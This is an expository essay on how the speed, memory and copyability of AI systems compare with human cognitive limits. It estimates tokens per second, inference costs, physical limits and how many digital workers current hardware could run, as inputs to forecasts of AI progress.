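# How freedom from human cognitive limits affects the pace and reach of artificial intelligence

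## The argument, and the human limits it starts from

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computers, which differ from brains in ways that affect how quickly the technology develops. A program runs faster on a faster chip and can run on thousands of machines at once. One machine can load whatever another has stored. A person has one brain, cannot speed it up much, and needs about two decades of upbringing and schooling before doing skilled work. Since the 1960s, writers on AI have argued from these differences that machines able to match people would soon surpass them, and many current forecasts use the same reasoning.

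Set out in numbered steps, the argument goes:

1. Human thought depends on the brain, even when people work in groups and with tools, and biology holds the brain's size, speed, memory and connections within narrow bounds.
2. Digital systems do not share those bounds, though they have limits of their own.
3. The advantages this gives them grow as computing power grows.
4. So AI need not stop at the human level.
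5. And once AI comes near the human level, it may pass it quickly.

To support the first two steps, Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that the brain is a very specific organ, so human abilities are nowhere near a hard limit. He notes that cognitive ability varies a good deal among people and across species, and that machines already match or beat people at calculation, some games and image recognition. This is decent evidence that the human level is not a natural ceiling, but it doesn't show how far above that level abilities could go.

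Steps 4 and 5 are separate claims, and a person can accept one and reject the other. Step 4 concerns *reach*, meaning what AI can eventually do that people cannot, however long it takes. Step 5 concerns *pace*, meaning how quickly AI capability grows over calendar time. A machine that thought exactly as a good engineer does, but fifty times faster, would finish a year's work in about a week. That could greatly increase the pace, but the machine would never produce anything the engineer could not have produced given enough years. A slow machine that could keep an entire legal code in view while considering one clause might find things no lawyer ever would, without increasing the pace at all.

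Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report first posted in June 2026 and since revised. They ask how smart machines can get in principle and, separately, how quickly they will get smarter. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system about as capable as a median person, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) to mean one that would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years. They think AI is unlikely to level off around the human level, at least if one counts what large groups of AI systems can do together. Step 4 therefore looks stronger for large groups of machines than for any single one.

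Step 5 does not follow from the first three steps alone. It also requires either that computing power keep growing quickly for independent reasons, or that the machines do AI research themselves, so that their advantages help produce better machines. I. J. Good in 1965 and Ray Solomonoff in 1985 based their growth arguments on the second route. In a 2013 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher noted that a list of machine advantages lends some support to the idea of runaway improvement, but that someone still has to show that these advantages are the kind that produce it.

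### What computing power means here

The leading AI systems today are language models, programs that take in text and predict how it continues. A model's *weights* are the many billions of numbers that store what it has learned. *Training* adjusts those numbers repeatedly, using a vast body of text and, later, the results of practice tasks. *Inference* is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a job. A company pays for training once per model and for inference every time somebody uses the model.

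Models read and write *tokens*, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so a model cannot write the end of a chain of reasoning before the middle. *Serial speed* is how fast one running system completes steps that must happen in order. The *context window* is how much text a model can take into account at once; a window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words. A *copy* is one running instance of a model, and many copies can run at once from the same weights if there are enough chips.

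Processing text in the context window doesn't change a model's weights. If a copy of the model works out something useful, it loses that result once the text leaves the window, unless somebody saves the text or trains the model on it. Genewein and colleagues count *continual learning*, or lasting learning from experience after training has ended, among the practical weaknesses of today's models.

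Engineers count computing work in *FLOP*, single arithmetic operations, and rate chips by how many they perform per second. *Effective compute* adjusts computing power for better algorithms, so a method that reaches the same result with half the operations doubles effective compute on the same chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year through better hardware, higher spending and better algorithms, and that this trend would bring a thousandfold increase by the end of the decade. By their figures, computing power per dollar has historically improved about 1.5 times a year, which leaves a factor of nearly seven for spending and algorithms together. Continuing the tenfold trend therefore depends mostly on investors spending more and researchers finding more efficient algorithms.

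### Time, computation and communication

Psychology gives a more useful account of step 1 than a list of brain parts does. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) traces much of what is distinctive about human thinking to three limits.

People have to learn everything they know within one lifetime, which provides well under a million hours of experience. To survive, they often have to learn from far less, since nobody gets thousands of examples from which to learn what a tiger looks like. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, trained on more than 400 billion tokens. Griffiths calculates that speaking that much text at 150 words a minute would take over 5,000 years without a break. He counts each token as a whole word. At three quarters of a word per token, the figure is about 3,800 years, which is still many times longer than a human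 life.

People also have limited computation. A computer scientist with a deadline can assign more processors to a problem, whereas a person has a single brain of fixed capacity and has to economise, for instance by breaking the problem into subgoals. The Rubik's cube gives a feel for the cost. Computer analysis has established that no position needs more than 20 moves, while the methods of the fastest human solvers take around 50. (The human methods do fit in a short booklet. The shortest solutions fill a gigantic lookup table.)

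Human communication is also limited. People cannot copy the contents of one brain into another, so they can share their experience only through speech, writing or demonstration.

Griffiths describes these constraints as cascading, because a shortage of time makes a brain's fixed capacity more of a handicap, and the lack of any direct link between brains makes it hard to use the capacity of others. A chemist with a year to find a better catalyst, for example, cannot add a second brain, so the deadline limits her more than it would a machine that could add processors. She can recruit other chemists, but they have to learn what she knows through talk and papers, which takes up part of the year, and they will misunderstand some of it. When she retires, much of her knowledge goes with her, and her successors spend their own limited time learning it again. If she could copy her knowledge directly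 to others, the limits on her time and brain capacity would matter less too. Griffiths remarks that being destroyed may not be a bad outcome for an intelligent system that has already passed its data to another instance.

Machines face the same limits as people in some settings. Some sciences, such as cosmology and particle physics, have little data to learn from. Software that adapts to a new user has to do so quickly or lose the user, and a space probe with little power and a slow radio link faces all three limits at once. In these cases the limits come from the task, so they apply to both people and machines. Griffiths also holds that human limits gave people their talent for learning quickly from little data, so freedom from them may not be purely a gain.

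### The figures for the brain

The numbers usually cited for the argument come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014); AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage. Bostrom writes that neurons fire at a peak of about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Anything the brain does in under a second therefore cannot take much more than a hundred sequential steps. The brain makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once.

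A peak firing rate of 200 Hz is somewhat low. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, recorded 92 fast-firing cells in slices of brain tissue that surgeons had removed from patients, most of whom had epilepsy. They applied increasingly strong half-second pulses of current to each cell until its signals broke down. The highest sustained rate averaged 338 Hz, and individual cells ranged from 191 to 641 Hz. These cells are a specialised inhibitory type, so most cortical neurons are presumably slower. Using the fastest cell's rate would only reduce Bostrom's ratio from ten million to about three million.

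The larger problem with the ratio is that a neuron's firing and a processor's cycle are not equal amounts of work. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second on chips that run at 2 billion cycles a second. Each token then takes 20 million cycles, so producing a single piece of a word uses up the ten-million-fold advantage. The ratio shows that the hardware could support fast sequential work, but it doesn't measure how much faster a machine thinks.

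Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, compared with 300 million for light. Bostrom uses this to estimate how large a mind can be and still work as a single unit. If a signal has to cross the system and return within 10 milliseconds, a biological brain must be smaller than about 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic one could be as large as a dwarf planet. But a human brain takes up little more than a litre, so the skull and the body's energy supply limit its size long before signal speed does. According to Carlsmith, the brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, with 100 trillion to a quadrillion connections between them, and runs on only about 20 watts, which is an advantage.

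Bostrom puts the capacity of working memory, the store for what a person has in mind at a given moment, at four or five chunks. A chunk is a meaningful group of items. The digits 9, 1, 1, for example, are one chunk for anyone who knows the American emergency number. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* traces the estimate from George Miller's seven items to Nelson Cowan's four chunks, and shows how much it varies with the material. People recall around eight digits and close to six concrete words, but four or five colours and only one or two shaded cubes. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* cites Chen and Cowan's finding that the number drops to about three chunks when experimenters keep people from silently rehearsing a list. Four is a fair round number, but dividing a context window of a million tokens by it would be misleading, because one chunk in an expert's mind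 can stand for a whole theory, while a token is a fragment of text. Bostrom warns against the equivalent comparison with computer memory.

For long-term memory he cites an estimate of about a billion bits, less than a cheap phone holds, and adds that people take in information so slowly that it is unclear whether anyone fills that capacity in a lifetime. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses deliver about a billion bits a second, while a person's behaviour contains about 10 bits a second. Speech runs a little higher, at about 39 bits a second across 17 languages. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains the measure using typing, where the choice of key counts as information but the force of the keystroke does not, because it doesn't change the text. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the figure of 10 bits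 ignores the unconscious control of movement, which they say carries most of a person's information. They accept that it appears to hold for deliberate thought, which is the kind that matters for forecasting research.

### Three lists of machine advantages

Several writers have listed the advantages that digital minds could have over human ones. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) sorts them into hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and freedom from human handicaps such as biased reasoning. Bostrom's 2014 list has ten entries, five for hardware and five for software, and the DeepMind table has six.

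| Kind of advantage | Sotala | Bostrom, in AI Impacts | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Serial processing power | Speed of elements; speed of internal signals | Internal processing speed; input and output speed |
| Size and memory | Parallel power and memory | Number of elements; storage capacity | Working memory and memorisation |
| Copying | Copyability | Duplicability | Lossless replication, including memories |
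| Sharing what one has learned | Better communication; transfer of skills | Memory sharing | High-bandwidth sharing of experience |
| Common purpose | Perfect co-operation | Goal coordination | No entry |
| Changing the mind itself | Better algorithms; new mental modules; adjustable motivation | Editability; new modules and algorithms | No entry |
| Durability | Freedom from boredom and fatigue | Reliability, lifespan, sensors | Moving between computers |
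| Freedom from human biases | A category of its own | No entry | No entry |

Speed, memory, copying and sharing appear in all three lists. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the lists are all based on the same few facts about computers, and none measures how much an advantage adds to finished work.

Sotala is the most explicit about how small advantages add up and what limits them. A mind with a 10% speed advantage gains more than an extra month every year. Extra processors speed up only the part of a task that can be divided among them, so a thousand times the hardware may make the whole task much less than a thousand times faster. A child takes nine months to gestate and two or three decades to become productive, while a copy of a digital mind needs only the hardware to run on. In 2012, nobody knew how much hardware that would be. The estimates he collected ran from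 today's ordinary computers up to 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second for purpose-built AI, and from 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> for a simulated human brain. Forecasters can now look at how much hardware existing models use instead of guessing across that range.

Bostrom adds the physical figures and a more vivid picture of how programs could share knowledge. He suggests that a billion copies of a program could periodically synchronise their databases, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. For this to work, he says, the copies must store what they know in a common format.

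Genewein and colleagues add evidence from working systems to the list: language models already take in several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet. Identical copies can swap files and also pool the changes that training makes to their weights. Genewein and colleagues also note drawbacks. Analogue computation, which is closer to what brains do, could in principle use less energy, and digital systems have to convert signals whenever they deal with the physical world. Experiments on organisms or economies still run in real time.

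Some entries are missing from the newest list because Genewein and colleagues restrict their table to properties that grow with computing power and treat self-improvement separately, as one of several routes to superintelligence. The restriction also fits a concern Sotala raised about his own list. Nearly everything on it apart from hardware and copying depends on minds being easy to understand and modify, and he left open whether they would be. Nobody has to understand a trained model to run it faster or copy it whole, but the same isn't true of taking one skill out of it and installing that skill in a different model. A forecast that uses only speed, memory, copying and the pooling of experience among identical copies is therefore better supported than one that also assumes machines can redesign their own minds at will.

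### What a forecaster has to estimate

Turning the argument into a forecast means putting a number on each advantage and then subtracting what gets lost on the way to actual progress. Several of the numbers multiply, so errors compound. Five factors that are each too high by a factor of two give an answer 32 times too high. The quantities, in the order in which each feeds the next, are:

1. The serial speed of one copy compared with one person, on work that both can do.
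2. The number of copies that the available chips can run. Together with speed this gives a count of *digital workers*, where one digital worker is the amount of machine work equal to one person's working day, on tasks the machine can do.
3. What larger memory and shared learning add to each worker's output.
4. The loss when copies repeat each other's work and mistakes. Growth models express it with a *parallel exponent*, λ (lambda), the power to which they raise research labour. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times the workers bring ten times the progress.
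5. The loss to waiting, for experiments to finish and for computing power to come free. Here the key number is the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input to research, such as labour, can replace another, such as computing power. When σ is low, extra workers mostly queue for the same chips.
6. Whether the progress that remains makes the next round of progress faster, or whether new ideas get harder to find quickly enough to cancel the gain.
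7. Reach, which needs its own estimate, since no value for the first six settles which problems lie beyond people at any speed.

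## Measuring how fast one machine works against one person

Three common measures of a machine's speed relative to a person's are how fast their components switch, how many words each gets through per second, and how long each takes to finish the same job. For the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, machines are about ten million times faster by component speed and about eight to two hundred times faster by words per second. On whole jobs, results range from the machine being much faster to it being slower than the person. Forecasting research progress requires the whole-job measure, which has the least data.

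Serial speed needs a separate estimate because extra copies can't always replace it. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, uses the example of looking up a fact online. Someone working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would.

### Component speed

Bostrom's ratio of ten million is based on processor cycles, but a language model uses more than 20 million cycles on a single token. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a short online post, explains why, using the example of the A100, a 2020 Nvidia chip that runs at 1.41 GHz. Fetching data from the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 cycles, and from the next nearest, 200 to 350. Language models consist mostly of matrix multiplications, and even the smallest of these takes 4.5 microseconds, or more than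 6,000 cycles. One large enough to make good use of the chip takes around 100 microseconds. A typical large model must perform at least 200 of these one after another for each token, which adds up to 20 milliseconds, or 50 tokens a second.

The ratio also leaves out how much the brain does at once. If each of its 100 trillion or more connections passes about ten signals a second, the brain passes at least 10<sup>15</sup> a second. The post uses the same number for the brain's computing power and puts the H100, Nvidia's 2022 chip, roughly level with it. So one brain and one chip do about the same work per second, even though the chip's clock is millions of times faster. The figure for the brain is uncertain and could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

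The post concludes from this that the models of its day did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, which goes too far. By its own arithmetic, a language model running on as much computing power as a brain has could produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. No person can use that capacity to produce a thousand words a second, and the difference matters to someone waiting for an answer.

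Clock speed is a fair guide for work made of very short steps, but a poor one when each useful step takes billions of operations, as in a language model. By one estimate in the discussion below the post, computers multiply 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times faster than people, but write text only about twenty times faster.

### Tokens against thoughts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared the speeds of people and models in tokens in October 2025. It assumed that people think at 380 words a minute. At three quarters of a word per token, this comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 8.3 a second. A model that writes 100 tokens a second is then 12 times as fast as a person.

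The figure of 380 words a minute comes from a small psychology literature on inner speech. In *The Rate of Inner Speech*, Korba (1990) had people solve verbal problems silently while he recorded the electrical activity of their speech muscles. Afterwards they reported the clipped words that had gone through their heads, then expanded them into a full statement of how they had solved the problem. According to *What will GPT 2030 look like*, a 2023 forecast, the clipped version ran at 380 words a minute and the full version at about 4,200. The forecast uses 380 partly because it is close to the rates for reading (300 words a minute) and listening (about 400). Ordinary speech is slower, at 160.

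The model's lead depends heavily on which rate of human thought is used. If a person thinks at 4,200 words a minute, or 93 tokens a second, the model is barely faster, but if they think at the rate of speech, it is 28 times as fast. The figure of 4,200 has some merit, since models tend to reason in wordy, fairly complete sentences, and one word of a person's clipped inner speech may mean as much as ten of a model's. Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016), in *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, tested inner speech in full sentences and found it faster than speech aloud, because it doesn't require moving the lips and tongue. But their participants timed themselves, and Korba's reported on their own thoughts, so the estimates of human speed are uncertain.

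Tokens per second works well as a measure when the person and the machine need about the same number of words for the same result. Epoch AI points out that it understates the machine's speed in translation, because GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, translates with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. In software work, the model uses more tokens than that time would suggest, so the measure overstates its speed.

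### Clock time on whole tasks

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has a set of software tasks with known completion times for skilled people. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour. A person thinking at 8.3 tokens a second gets through about 30,000 in that hour, so the model used between 3 and 33 times as many.

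At 100 tokens a second, 100,000 tokens take 17 minutes and a million take 2.8 hours. The model that looked 12 times faster than a person is therefore between 3.6 times faster and 2.8 times slower. To match a person's speed, it would have to write about 28 tokens a second on the tasks that use the fewest tokens and 280 on those that use the most. These results don't depend on the rate of inner speech, because they compare the machine's time with an hour on the clock.

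These times are estimates from token counts, not direct measurements. The real times could be shorter if the model read some of those tokens rather than writing them, since reading is much faster. They could be longer because agents also run programs and wait for the results. The calculation applies only to tasks the model can finish.

Clock times for large jobs are starting to appear. One recent feat that Genewein and colleagues list is the conversion of Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. If a line takes ten tokens, a single copy writing 100 tokens a second could type out the program in about 14 hours. Most of the two weeks presumably went on reasoning, testing and repair, so typing speed would be a poor guide to how long such a job takes. The figure also doesn't measure the speed of a single copy, since several copies can divide a job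 like this, and they give no human team's time on the same conversion for comparison.

A machine can match people in quality well before it matches them in speed, as an older comparison from chess shows. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue played at about the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion, but it needed a supercomputer to do so. According to the discussion under the clock-speed post, programs on ordinary computers could also reach the level of top players if they had orders of magnitude more time to think.

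### What sets the speed of a token

A model makes a separate pass through all its weights for each token it writes, because each token depends on the ones before it. Input tokens are all available from the start, so the chips can process them together. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) gives figures for both cases, using a model with 540 billion weights on 64 Google chips. Reading input in large batches kept the chips at 76% of their peak arithmetic rate. Writing for a few users took 29 milliseconds per token, or about 34 tokens a second.

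The chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory for each pass, and this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) gives the example of a small model with 1.48 billion weights, which fill 2.96 gigabytes at two bytes each. A graphics card that reads 936 gigabytes a second needs 3.2 milliseconds to fetch them, so it cannot make more than 316 passes a second. The measured peak was 200 passes a second because of other overheads.

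Fetching the weights for a single user is wasteful, so providers process requests from many users together, in a *batch*. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token on one chip as

time per token = max( pN / B , 2Nb / C )

where N is the number of weights, p the bytes each one takes up, B the bytes the chip can read per second, b the number of users in the batch, and C the chip's operations per second. The first term is the time to fetch the weights, the second the time to do the arithmetic. The slower of the two sets the pace, because a chip can do both at once. On an H100 with two-byte weights, they are equal at about 300 users. Below that number, an extra user costs almost nothing and slows nobody down. Above it, everybody's tokens arrive more slowly. Long documents make things worse, since the chip must also fetch a separate record of each user's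 text, and users cannot share those.

A provider can go faster by spreading the weights over several chips, so that each has less to fetch. But the chips must then combine their partial results about four times in every layer of the model, and the more chips take part, the longer each exchange takes. Erdil's simple version of the calculation assumes one microsecond for a signal between neighbouring chips. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights in 80 layers, his formula gives:

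| H100 chips | Time fetching weights | Time exchanging results | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 ms | none | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

The single-chip row is hypothetical because the weights would not fit in one H100's memory. Past 26 chips, adding hardware makes the model slower. Erdil's fuller model also counts the delay in starting each multiplication and each exchange, about 11 microseconds together. Over 80 layers, these delays alone add about 3.5 milliseconds to every token.

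Larger models are slower, though less than in proportion to their size. Erdil finds that the shortest possible time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights. Google's PaLM models fit this well, with best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. A model a hundred times larger should therefore write about ten times more slowly on the same chips.

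*Speculative decoding* is a widely used way around the rule of one pass per token. A small, quick model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that token, and the small model starts again from there. The checking rule ensures that the text has the same statistical properties as text written by the large model alone. Erdil estimates that large models accept 70 to 90% of drafted tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, the method doubles the speed from 35 to 71 tokens a second and raises the cost per million tokens only from $6.54 to $7.33.

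Better chips have raised the speed of a single copy only modestly. Erdil calculates that Llama 3 70B, with each weight stored in one byte, could generate at most 105 tokens a second on Nvidia's 2017 chip, 132 on its 2020 chip and 152 on the H100. Arithmetic speed per chip rose about eightfold over the same three generations. If this continues, most of the growth in computing power will go into running more copies, and forecasts that raise serial speed in line with total computing power will be far too high. Speed can still jump when chip designers abandon the usual layout, as some have done.

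### Why faster tokens cost more

*What will GPT 2030 look like* took the optimistic view that a provider could make a model k<sup>2</sup> times faster by accepting k times less total output from the same chips. A model at five times human speed could then run at 125 times human speed for five times the cost per token. The reasoning was that dividing a matrix multiplication into eight blocks only doubles the data that has to move, so the extra chips mostly increase speed.

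Erdil argues that providers don't do this because exchanging data between chips takes time. As the number of chips grows, each exchange involves more of them and takes longer, until the delay cancels the gain. The links between chips can also carry only so much data. Every user in a batch adds data to each exchange, so a provider that wants speed has to serve fewer users at once, and each user pays for a larger share of the chips' time.

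His figures for H100s at $2 an hour show how high the cost becomes. The last column below is calculated from his number of chips and his top speed, at which the chips serve only one user.

| Model | Economical speed (tokens a second) | Cost per million tokens | Top speed (tokens a second) | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | $0.27 | 189 | about $71 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | $1.31 | 122 | about $219 |
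| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | $1.10 | 215 | about $36 |

Seven chips serve 136 users of Llama 3 70B together at the economical setting. At top speed, 24 chips serve one person, who gets tokens less than twice as fast for about 260 times the money. Nobody would sell the service at that setting, since a provider can surely fit in a few more users for a slight loss of speed. Customers do pay heavily for speed, though. Erdil had to assume that a token's value to the buyer rises with the third or fourth power of its delivery speed to reproduce what providers actually offered.

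Actual premiums for speed are lower than those in the last column of the table. Moonshot, a Chinese company, offered to raise the speed of its Kimi model from 10 to 40 tokens a second for twice the usual price, rising to four times after an introductory month (Willison, 2025). Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's tokens for a one-hour software task cost $1 to $10, while an engineer's hour costs $50 to $100. At four times the price, the tokens would cost $4 to $40, which is still less than the engineer.

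### Speeds on sale in 2026

The fastest services run on chips that keep a model's weights in memory on the chip itself, which removes most of the delay in fetching them. Cerebras, an American company, makes such a chip from an entire silicon wafer. The *Cerebras* page from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, lists speeds for autumn 2026 of about 1,700 to 1,800 tokens a second for gpt-oss-120b, a small open model from OpenAI, at a blended price of $0.39 per million tokens. At that rate the model writes a person's daily 240,000 tokens in under two and a half minutes. Its low price shows that high speed need not be expensive on suitable hardware. But the model scores only 12 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, far behind the leading models.

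Cerebras announced in August that its chips run OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second (Er, 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*). This is the highest figure for a leading model, and it comes from the seller. Er puts it at 11 times the speed Artificial Analysis reports for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5 times that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in its fast mode, implying about 68 and 150 tokens a second. On conventional chips, the developers of vLLM, a free program for serving models, report 163 tokens a second for Qwen 3.5 397B serving a single user.

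The table shows these speeds as multiples of a person's 8.3 tokens a second, along with the time each system would need to write the 100,000 to a million tokens that GPT-5 used on one-hour tasks.

| System | Tokens a second | Multiple of human rate | Time for a one-hour task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 8 | 1 | 3.4 to 34 hours | *What will GPT 2030 look like* |
| Fable 5, 2026 | 68 (implied) | 8 | 24 minutes to 4.1 hours | Er |
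| Qwen 3.5 397B, 2026 | 163 | 20 | 10 minutes to 1.7 hours | vLLM |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, 2026 | up to 750 | 90 | 2 to 22 minutes | Er |
| gpt-oss-120b on Cerebras, 2026 | about 1,700 | 200 | 1 to 10 minutes | Artificial Analysis |

The task times assume that every model could do the work and would need as many tokens as GPT-5 did. That is doubtful for all of them, especially gpt-oss-120b, which may well fail the harder tasks at any speed. If the seller's figure for Ultrafast is accurate, a leading model on special hardware would finish the writing and reasoning for an hour's software work between about 3 and 27 times faster than a person. At the speed implied for Fable 5, the range is from about two and a half times faster to four times slower. The 2023 forecast was that models would process 5 times as many words a minute as people in 2030, with a likely range of 0.5 to 20. Ultrafast,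 at 90 times, is already well above that range, but the forecast was for chips set up to maximise total output and allowed for much higher speeds for a higher price.

### How far off the physical limits are

Genewein and colleagues list physical limits on any computer, including the speed of light, the energy needed to erase information, and ceilings on how fast matter can compute and how much information it can hold. They don't say how close today's machines come to these limits, but a rough estimate is possible.

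Computer chips could use far less energy before reaching the physical minimum. Landauer's principle sets the least energy for erasing one bit at about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules at room temperature. An H100 drawing 700 watts for 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second uses 7 × 10<sup>-13</sup> joules per operation. Even if each operation has to erase a thousand bits, the chip uses over 200,000 times the minimum. The brain, at 20 watts for a similar amount of work, uses about 35 times less energy than the chip but still thousands of times the same minimum. Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation, about 10<sup>50</sup> bits a second for each kilogram of matter, is more than thirty orders of magnitude beyond current chips, too far away to affect any forecast.

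The speed of light is a closer constraint because it affects every exchange between chips. Light covers 300 metres in a microsecond, while chips in the same rack are a metre or two apart, so nearly all of Erdil's one-microsecond delay comes from the equipment and software that handle the signal. If engineers cut that delay a hundredfold and eliminated the start-up delays, Llama 3 70B could, by his simple formula, generate about 4,500 tokens a second, around 540 times the human rate, on some 560 chips with memory no faster than today's.

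A more radical design would give every weight its own multiplying circuit. A contributor to the discussion of clock speeds, who works on AI chips, estimates that a model with 175 billion weights would then need about 310,000 times the silicon of one H100 and could run roughly a million times faster than a brain. He met the objection that signals would take too long to cross that much silicon. It would cover some 300 square metres, which light takes about 60 nanoseconds to cross. With 200 crossings per token, the limit would be around 85,000 tokens a second, or 10,000 times the human rate. Placing each layer's circuits next to one another would shorten most of the crossings and might make the model another ten times faster. That would bring it to about 100,000 times the human rate, still a hundredth of what the comparison of clock speeds suggests.

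## Counting the copies that the available chips can run

Since most new computing power goes into running more copies, a forecaster also needs to know how much work those copies can do in total. This depends on how much hardware each copy needs and how much work it does in a day.

### What copying a model involves

A trained model is a file of weights. Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot, has a trillion of them, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the file at 500 gigabytes, or half a byte per weight. Sending the file over a one-gigabit connection takes a little over an hour. Even with time to install and test the software, a new site could be running the model within hours. The copy has everything that training put into the original, which a human recruit would need two decades or more to acquire.

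Starting another copy at a site that already runs the model is even quicker, because the weights are already loaded and the new copy needs only its own record of the text it is working on. For Kimi K2.6, the record for 8,000 tokens of text takes up about 280 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the space the weights need. An operator can save this record to pause a copy and load it later to resume. Duplicating the record gives two copies that continue from the same point, each with everything the first had read and worked out. If an agent (a model that carries out a long task with tools such as a web browser) has spent a day learning a large program, its owner can make fifty copies of it that evening and give each a different fault to repair, which is impossible with a human engineer.

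*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that the number of digital minds could grow exponentially as long as each earned enough to pay for its hardware. It also notes that an owner who deletes one digital mind can immediately replace it with a fully formed copy of the newest edition. A company can therefore upgrade its whole machine workforce at about the same time.

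Copying an AI model takes hours only when chips are available to run the copy. Once every chip is busy, more copies have to wait for more chips and a data centre to house them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the time to build a gigawatt-scale data centre at about two years. That is roughly a tenth of the time it takes to raise and train a person, a much smaller advantage than the speed of copying a file would suggest.

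### Epoch AI's count of October 2025

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI had the hardware to run. It used press reports suggesting that the company had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents (the number of H100s that would match its chips' combined peak arithmetic speed), with about 44%, or 480,000, running models rather than training them or doing experiments. Chips running language models reach only a fraction of their peak speed, which Epoch AI assumed to be 5 to 30%. That gave around 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a day.

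OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-5. Epoch AI guessed that the model uses between 50 and 300 billion weights for each token. Each weight takes two operations, so a token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. Dividing the daily total of FLOP by this figure gives somewhere between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

A second estimate of the same number came from usage figures. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. If the average message took 4,000 tokens, and customers who reach the models through their own software added another quarter, the total was 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion. It saw some support for this in the 980 trillion tokens Google reported for July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day, but the support is weak because Google's totals probably include input as well as output.

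The last step converts tokens into a number of workers. At 240,000 tokens per person per day, the figure based on inner speech, 19 trillion tokens equal a day of thinking by about 80 million people. GPT-5's token use on METR's software tasks, however, comes to 0.8 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two conversions and estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

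The top of that interval is 750 times the bottom, so 7 million is best read as "probably millions". The median is still close to the middle of the task-based range, and readers who distrust the research on inner speech can leave it out without changing the answer much. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, and the leading AI laboratories together have around 10,000.

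The count assumes that OpenAI gives all of its inference compute to this work, which would mean shutting off ChatGPT. If the company also stopped training and experiments, it could run a little over twice as many workers. The count also assumes that other jobs need about as many tokens per hour as METR's software tasks. It covers only work that GPT-5 can finish, and Epoch AI says this doesn't amount to doing the jobs of 7 million employees.

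### Counting by the brain

An older method divides the available computing power by an estimate of the brain's, rather than counting tokens. If a brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, it performs about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> a day, so 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a day would match about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI's median estimate is 60 times higher.

Some of this gap comes from the difference in units. The 116,000 brains run around the clock, while a digital worker is defined by an eight-hour day. Working three shifts a day, the brains would equal about 350,000 digital workers, which reduces the gap to a factor of 20.

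The rest arises because, by Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 does a day's work with less computation than a brain. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, the 0.8 to 8 million tokens in a day's work take between 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. A brain performs about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations in eight hours, which is 6 to 360 times as many. This could be right, since much of the brain's activity goes on seeing, moving and running the body. But the model's total covers only tasks it can do, and these may be the ones that take the least computation.

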